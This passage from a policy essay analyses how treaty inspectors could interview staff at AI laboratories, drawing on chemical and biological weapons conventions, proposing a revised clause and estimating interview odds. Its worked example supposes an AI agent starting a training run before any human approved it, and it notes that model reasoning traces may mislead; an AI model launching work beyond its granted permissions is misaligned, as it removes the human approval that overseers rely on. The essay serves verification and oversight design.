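Companies matter more to an AI agreement than they did to the older treaties. Paragraph 46 obliges the state to supply information, but a government may know very little about a particular training run and may have no legal power to find out. In the United States, much of the current oversight is voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledges are not binding, and the companies set no date by which the auditors must finish. A government in this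 position would have to pass a law obliging companies to cooperate before it could honestly promise foreign inspectors an answer.

Without such a law, the company decides how much outsiders learn. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

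The state and the company may also want different things. A regulator might be glad to learn that a company had broken the rules, but in a secret government project the state and the company would be on the same side. If the clause treats them as a single "host", a company lawyer can use the state's right to object whenever the official in the room defers to the company. The treaty should therefore give the right to object only to the state and require an official to exercise it personally.

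The best compromise for employees is probably to require everyone the inspectors select to attend an interview, but let each person decline any question. Nobody would then need to explain to a manager why she went. A right to silence would matter because, as Scher notes, banned AI research could carry a prison sentence. A promise not to use a researcher's answers to prosecute her would make her more likely to talk. It would also protect some guilty people, so governments might want to exclude anyone who ordered a breach of the agreement.

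Leaders could also tell staff that they are free to speak. Scher cites a 1973 directive in which the CIA director ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. An AI company could easily issue a similar instruction, but it could also give the opposite order in private.

### Who is in the room?

Paragraph 46 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules requires a host-state representative to be present at interviews. The draft Biological Weapons Convention protocol might have let some witnesses exclude officials, and resolution 1441 on Iraq let the inspectors decide whether officials could attend.

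A host representative can correct a misunderstanding on the spot. But an AI company's representative could be the researcher's own manager, who influences her pay and promotion and may recognise a secret project from a single phrase. This seems worse than having a distant ministry official in the room.

Drafters also need to decide who may ask the questions. Under the general rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state can reject an inspector in advance, but once it has notice of an inspection, it may not remove anyone from that team. In the draft AI agreement, the inspected state and the state that requested a challenge inspection must both approve the inspectors.

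Companies already want similar control over who examines them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for the non-profit research group's six weeks of work inside OpenAI. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. An AI agreement should keep the chemical convention's rule against late vetoes, since a late veto would let the host remove the only interviewer who understands its training code.

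### The host's case against private interviews

Espionage is the most serious concern. A private interview gives a foreign official a lawful meeting with the people an intelligence service would like to recruit. Even a loyal engineer may reveal a training method while explaining why a run was harmless.

Hosts may also worry about coaching. An interviewer who expects to find a breach can suggest the answer, perhaps without meaning to, and the host cannot see how the question shaped the reply. A government that distrusts the inspectors will suspect coaching even if it didn't happen.

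An employee with a grievance could also make a false accusation. The host would then have to show that the alleged activity never took place. Harack and colleagues list the unequal burden of proof for such negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. For example, a company's logs of the runs it carried out cannot prove that there were no others.

Drafters could answer these concerns in several ways, none of which requires a host representative in the room.

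The witness could choose a companion, such as a lawyer or a colleague. This would give her support and provide a second account if somebody misquotes her. But an employer could pressure her to choose someone who will report back, much as Iraqi scientists in 2003 insisted on having an official present. Excluding officials and managers would only partly solve this problem.

A neutral observer acceptable to both sides could stop questions that strayed outside the mandate. This would address espionage and leading questions if the observer knew enough about AI to recognise an attempt to extract a trade secret. Few people know that much and have no ties to a leading company or an interested government. Scher suggests a comparable role for an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, who would approve search warrants.

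Sealed recordings could settle disputes about what each person said. The biological draft set a precedent in its rules for samples, under which the host and the investigators each kept a sealed duplicate and both had to be present when anyone broke the seal. A recording needs stricter handling because it identifies the speaker, and a host with its own copy might secretly open it. A neutral body could keep the only copy and, if the host alleged misconduct or misquotation, play only the disputed passage to both sides.

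An observer and a sealed recording would give the host reasonable protection against coaching and misquotation, and some against false accusations. Espionage would remain a risk, though interviews may add little to it at an ordinary company, where a foreign agent can already approach an engineer after work. This argument is weaker for a military laboratory, where the government controls such contacts much more closely. No rule about who is in the room can protect the witness from threats made before the interview.

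### What may inspectors ask?

The link to the mandate is worth keeping because it gives inspectors a reason for each question and the host some protection against a general search for secrets. It works only if the agreement contains rules specific enough to ask about. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governance goals can become concrete claims that another country can check. An inspector could ask little about a ban on "reckless development", but if the agreement requires a named person to approve every training run above a certain size, she can ask who approved a particular run and when.

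Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with the inspecting body in advance. A registered plan would also help settle disputes about whether an interview question is relevant, because asking whether the work departed from the plan would clearly be relevant.

An AI agreement could keep the host's right to object to a question as irrelevant, but require written reasons from both the host and the inspectors. For interviews, the BWC Ad Hoc Group's draft required a written explanation only from inspectors. But in field investigations, a host that objected to inspectors copying a document had to give its reason in writing for the report. Applying that requirement to interview questions would make a weak objection more embarrassing for the host.

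An AI agreement would have to change the draft biological protocol's right to object to questions on grounds of commercial secrecy. Inspectors at a vaccine plant can ask many useful questions that don't involve trade secrets. At an AI laboratory, however, the purpose of a run, the data and number of chips it used, and the permissions of the agents involved may all be secret, so a host with this right could block nearly every useful question.

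Removing all protection would not work either, because governments would probably refuse to sign. The openness a state needs to demonstrate compliance may also make it less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff.

A better approach is to let the employee answer and then restrict who can read the answer. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI works roughly this way. Transluce has editorial control over its report, OpenAI can request redactions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. Transluce can also state publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

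This would not be enough if the inspector worked for a rival government, as on a joint American and Chinese team. The clause could then limit answers to yes or no, a date, or a range, though this would leave less room for follow-up questions. Scher suggests a similar limit for computer code, where an automated reviewer might report only findings relevant to compliance.

Governments could settle much of this before any inspection. The chemical treaty's general rules refer to facility agreements between a state and the OPCW. A similar agreement for AI could list each laboratory's protected subjects and specify how inspectors would obtain the facts they need about each.

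### What follows a refusal?

Under the chemical treaty, inspectors "may" note a refusal, but an AI agreement should require them to do so. The treaty already requires inspectors to include in their report any ambiguities that the host fails to clear up.

AI companies have begun to accept this kind of record. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If companies accept this voluntarily, governments should find it one of the easier parts of the older clauses to keep.

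The report should distinguish between refusals by the state, the company and the employee. An official who blocks a question about approval procedures is withholding cooperation, but a researcher who declines to answer may be frightened or want a lawyer.

The written reply procedure needs a larger change. In an AI inspection, the state would probably have to forward a disputed question to the company, whose lawyers would draft the answer. The treaty should therefore give inspectors access to the witness as well as the written reply.

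When METR (2025) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company provided existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. A treaty could similarly require the host to reply to questions by a deadline, identify the records and people behind the reply, and let inspectors question those people about it.

Disputes also need a quick decision. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has separate protocols for dispute resolution and for employee discussions. When Transluce and OpenAI disagree over access, the matter goes to a contact at the company, then to its executives and the board committee. These steps may suit a pilot that lasts weeks, but they would take too long in an 84-hour inspection. Referring disputes to the draft AI agreement's Executive Council would be no better, because an accused government with a seat could block the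 decision. The neutral observer could rule on the spot, and any appeal could wait until after the interview.

### Who receives the record?

The chemical treaty gives the host a right to copies, which lets it check what has left the country and prepare a reply to any accusation. The host learns little more about the witness from the copy, because its official already heard the interview.

If the interview is private, though, the same rule would undo the privacy. Removing the witness's name would not help much, because only four or five people may know how a particular run started. The clause should give the host the findings and the facts behind them, but no transcripts or recordings. Inspectors should also avoid relying on one person's words alone, and if an answer leads them to a log entry, they can cite the entry instead.

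The draft AI agreement requires its central body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary, but another paragraph requires the same body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. To resolve this conflict, drafters would need to exempt witness identities from the second rule.

The host would still know whom the inspectors had asked for. Interviewing more people than necessary, including some chosen at random, would make it harder for the host to guess who had said something useful.

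### A revised clause

No government or researcher has proposed the following clause. It combines the choices that seem most defensible under each of the six questions.

1. Inspectors may interview anyone who, in the period named in the inspection mandate, could start, approve or alter the work under inspection, or who supervised such a person. This includes former staff, contractors and people who work remotely.
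2. The state where the person is shall make her available within 24 hours. She must attend but may decline any question.
3. The host and the employer shall release her from duties of confidentiality for the interview and shall not punish her for attending, answering or declining. The host shall not use her answers to prosecute her, unless she ordered a breach.
4. She may bring one companion, who may not be a government official or a manager of her employer. A neutral observer attends. No host representative does.
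5. Inspectors shall give the host a written list of topics beforehand, with the link between each topic and the mandate. The host may object to a topic as irrelevant or identify protected subjects, and shall give written reasons.
6. The observer rules on relevance. If a question touches a protected subject, the observer decides on the narrowest form of answer that meets the mandate.
7. Inspectors may put any unanswered question to the host in writing. The host shall reply within 12 hours, identify the records and people it relied on, and make those people available for interview.
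8. The report shall list each refusal, the reason given, and whether it came from the state, the company or an individual. It shall not name the individual.
9. A neutral body shall keep a sealed recording and open only passages in dispute. The host shall receive the findings and supporting facts, without names, transcripts or recordings.

Paragraph 5 is necessary because a host that is not in the room cannot object to individual questions. It has to raise its concerns beforehand, when it knows the topics but not the exact wording of the questions. Governments may well see this as the clause's greatest drawback.

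The time limits are also guesses. A 12-hour deadline is short for a government that has to question a company, but a longer one would use up too much of an 84-hour inspection.

### One question under three clauses

Suppose an agreement forbids AI agents from starting training runs without human approval. AI Frontiers lists a ban on AI systems starting training runs among the limits that inspectors inside a laboratory could enforce. A log shows that an agent's account started a run at 2.14 a.m. on 9 March. The approval field contains a researcher's name, but the time beside it is 9.05 a.m. Inspectors ask her whether the agent launched the run before anyone had approved it.

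Under paragraph 46, an official sits beside her. He objects that the mandate concerns the size of training runs and that the company's internal procedures are irrelevant. The team leader explains why the question matters, so the team sends it to the state in writing. The state asks the company and replies that a member of staff approved the run. The reply is true but leaves out when she approved it.

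The inspectors have no right to ask her the question again, so they have only the written reply. They can still ask the official to explain the discrepancy between the two times. If his explanation does not resolve it, they must record it in the report, but they leave without an explanation from anyone who was involved.

The draft facility-investigation clause might stop the inspectors sooner, because either the state or the researcher could have refused the interview if the disputed words on consent had stayed. The inspectors might also lack the log. The paragraph in the BWC Ad Hoc Group's text that would have let them examine records was disputed, and might have allowed it only "as a last resort". A similar rule at an AI company would keep records, the best evidence, from inspectors until other methods had failed.

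Suppose the inspectors have the log and she agrees to talk, with a government lawyer and her research director in the room. The official accepts that the question is relevant but objects that the agent's permissions are a commercial secret. The inspectors submit the question in writing with their reasons, and the state repeats the objection. The inquiry stops there, and the inspectors note the refusal in their report.

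Under the revised clause, she comes with a companion of her choice. The company has listed the agent's permissions as a protected subject, so the observer lets her answer only with a yes or no and a time. She says that nobody approved this particular run before 2.14 a.m., but that on 6 March she had given the agent standing permission to start small runs. The inspectors ask where the company recorded that permission and who else could have given it, then check the record.

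Inspectors may learn what happened and still be unable to say whether it was a breach, because that depends on whether standing permission counts as human approval. No interview rule can settle this, so the agreement would have to define approval. Otherwise a company could have one employee approve a thousand future runs at once and describe all of them as supervised.

If she had declined to answer, the inspectors could have questioned others on the permission list and asked for the agent's own records. The Transluce pilot will give its staff both transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs and the raw "chain of thought", the reasoning that some models write out before they act. Chemical plants have no close equivalent. Such records can help inspectors decide what to ask, but the model's reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, and a dishonest company could alter the records.

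The revised clause would also fail if someone had threatened the researcher the night before, or if the company had rewritten the log so that the approval appeared to come first. In the second case, inspectors would have had no reason to ask her the question.

### How far 84 hours go

If an AI agreement kept the older texts' limit of 84 hours, and staff were at work for half of that time, inspectors would have 42 working hours. If a three-hour briefing and two hours of planning also took place during working hours, 37 would remain. The biological draft allows two subgroups without the host's permission, so the team could hold at most 2 × 37 = 74 one-hour interviews, and only if inspectors did nothing else in those hours and lost no time to objections.

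Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, ten of whom know about a breach, and inspectors choose 74 people at random. The chance of missing all ten is the number of ways to choose 74 people from the 990 who don't know, divided by the number of ways to choose 74 from all 1,000:

C(990, 74) / C(1,000, 74) ≈ 0.46

The team therefore has about a 54% chance of interviewing at least one person who knows. To raise that to 95%, it would need about 258 interviews, roughly three and a half times as many as it has time for.

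Inspectors who reach such a person still need her to reveal something. If each person who knows has a one in ten chance of doing so when interviewed, the chance that the inspection produces a disclosure falls to about 7%. The one in ten is an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure.

Company logs would improve the odds considerably if the company had not falsified them. Suppose the logs show that 50 people could have started or approved the suspicious run, and suppose five of them know about the breach.

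| How inspectors choose | Interviews | Chance of reaching someone who knows |
|---|---|---|
| At random from 1,000 staff | 74 | 54% |
| At random, with interpretation doubling the length of each interview | 37 | 32% |
| At random from the 50 people in the logs | 20 | 93% |
| Everyone in the logs | 50 | certain, if the assumption holds |
| Everyone in the logs, then 24 others at random, when the logs point to the wrong people | 74 | 23% |

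The last row shows the risk of relying on records that the host controls. If the company has falsified its logs and none of the 50 knows anything, the team's only chance comes from the 24 people it picks at random. Logs are still the better starting point because the inspector can also use them to decide what to ask. A random interview might begin with "Have you seen anything unusual?", which is easy to deflect. But random interviews are worth holding because they guard against false logs and make it harder for the company to work out which records interested the team.

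Stationing inspectors permanently would largely remove the time limit. Scher proposes full-time auditors in selected organisations and notes that the US nuclear regulator has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. If two residents at an AI company each held two one-hour interviews a day, they could speak to all 1,000 employees in 250 working days, or about a year. Because everyone would be interviewed, an appointment would not single anyone out. The residents could also question people while their memories were fresh and return if a later log entry conflicted with an answer.

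By comparison, the draft AI agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory. If each followed the 84-hour schedule, inspectors could hold 1,480 interviews a year across a whole country. The draft would also embed American and Chinese auditors at selected high-risk organisations, though it does not specify how many.

After a year in the same office, though, resident inspectors may come to like the people they are supposed to question, or accept the company's explanations too readily. The host would also worry more about espionage, because a foreign inspector who eats lunch with the engineers every day will learn things that no clause on interviews covers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Resident inspectors would come closer to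 continuous monitoring, but would need even more labour.

Permanent presence also works only at sites that inspectors know about. At a hidden laboratory, they would still depend on a challenge inspection limited to 84 hours, with no staff list or logs to study beforehand.
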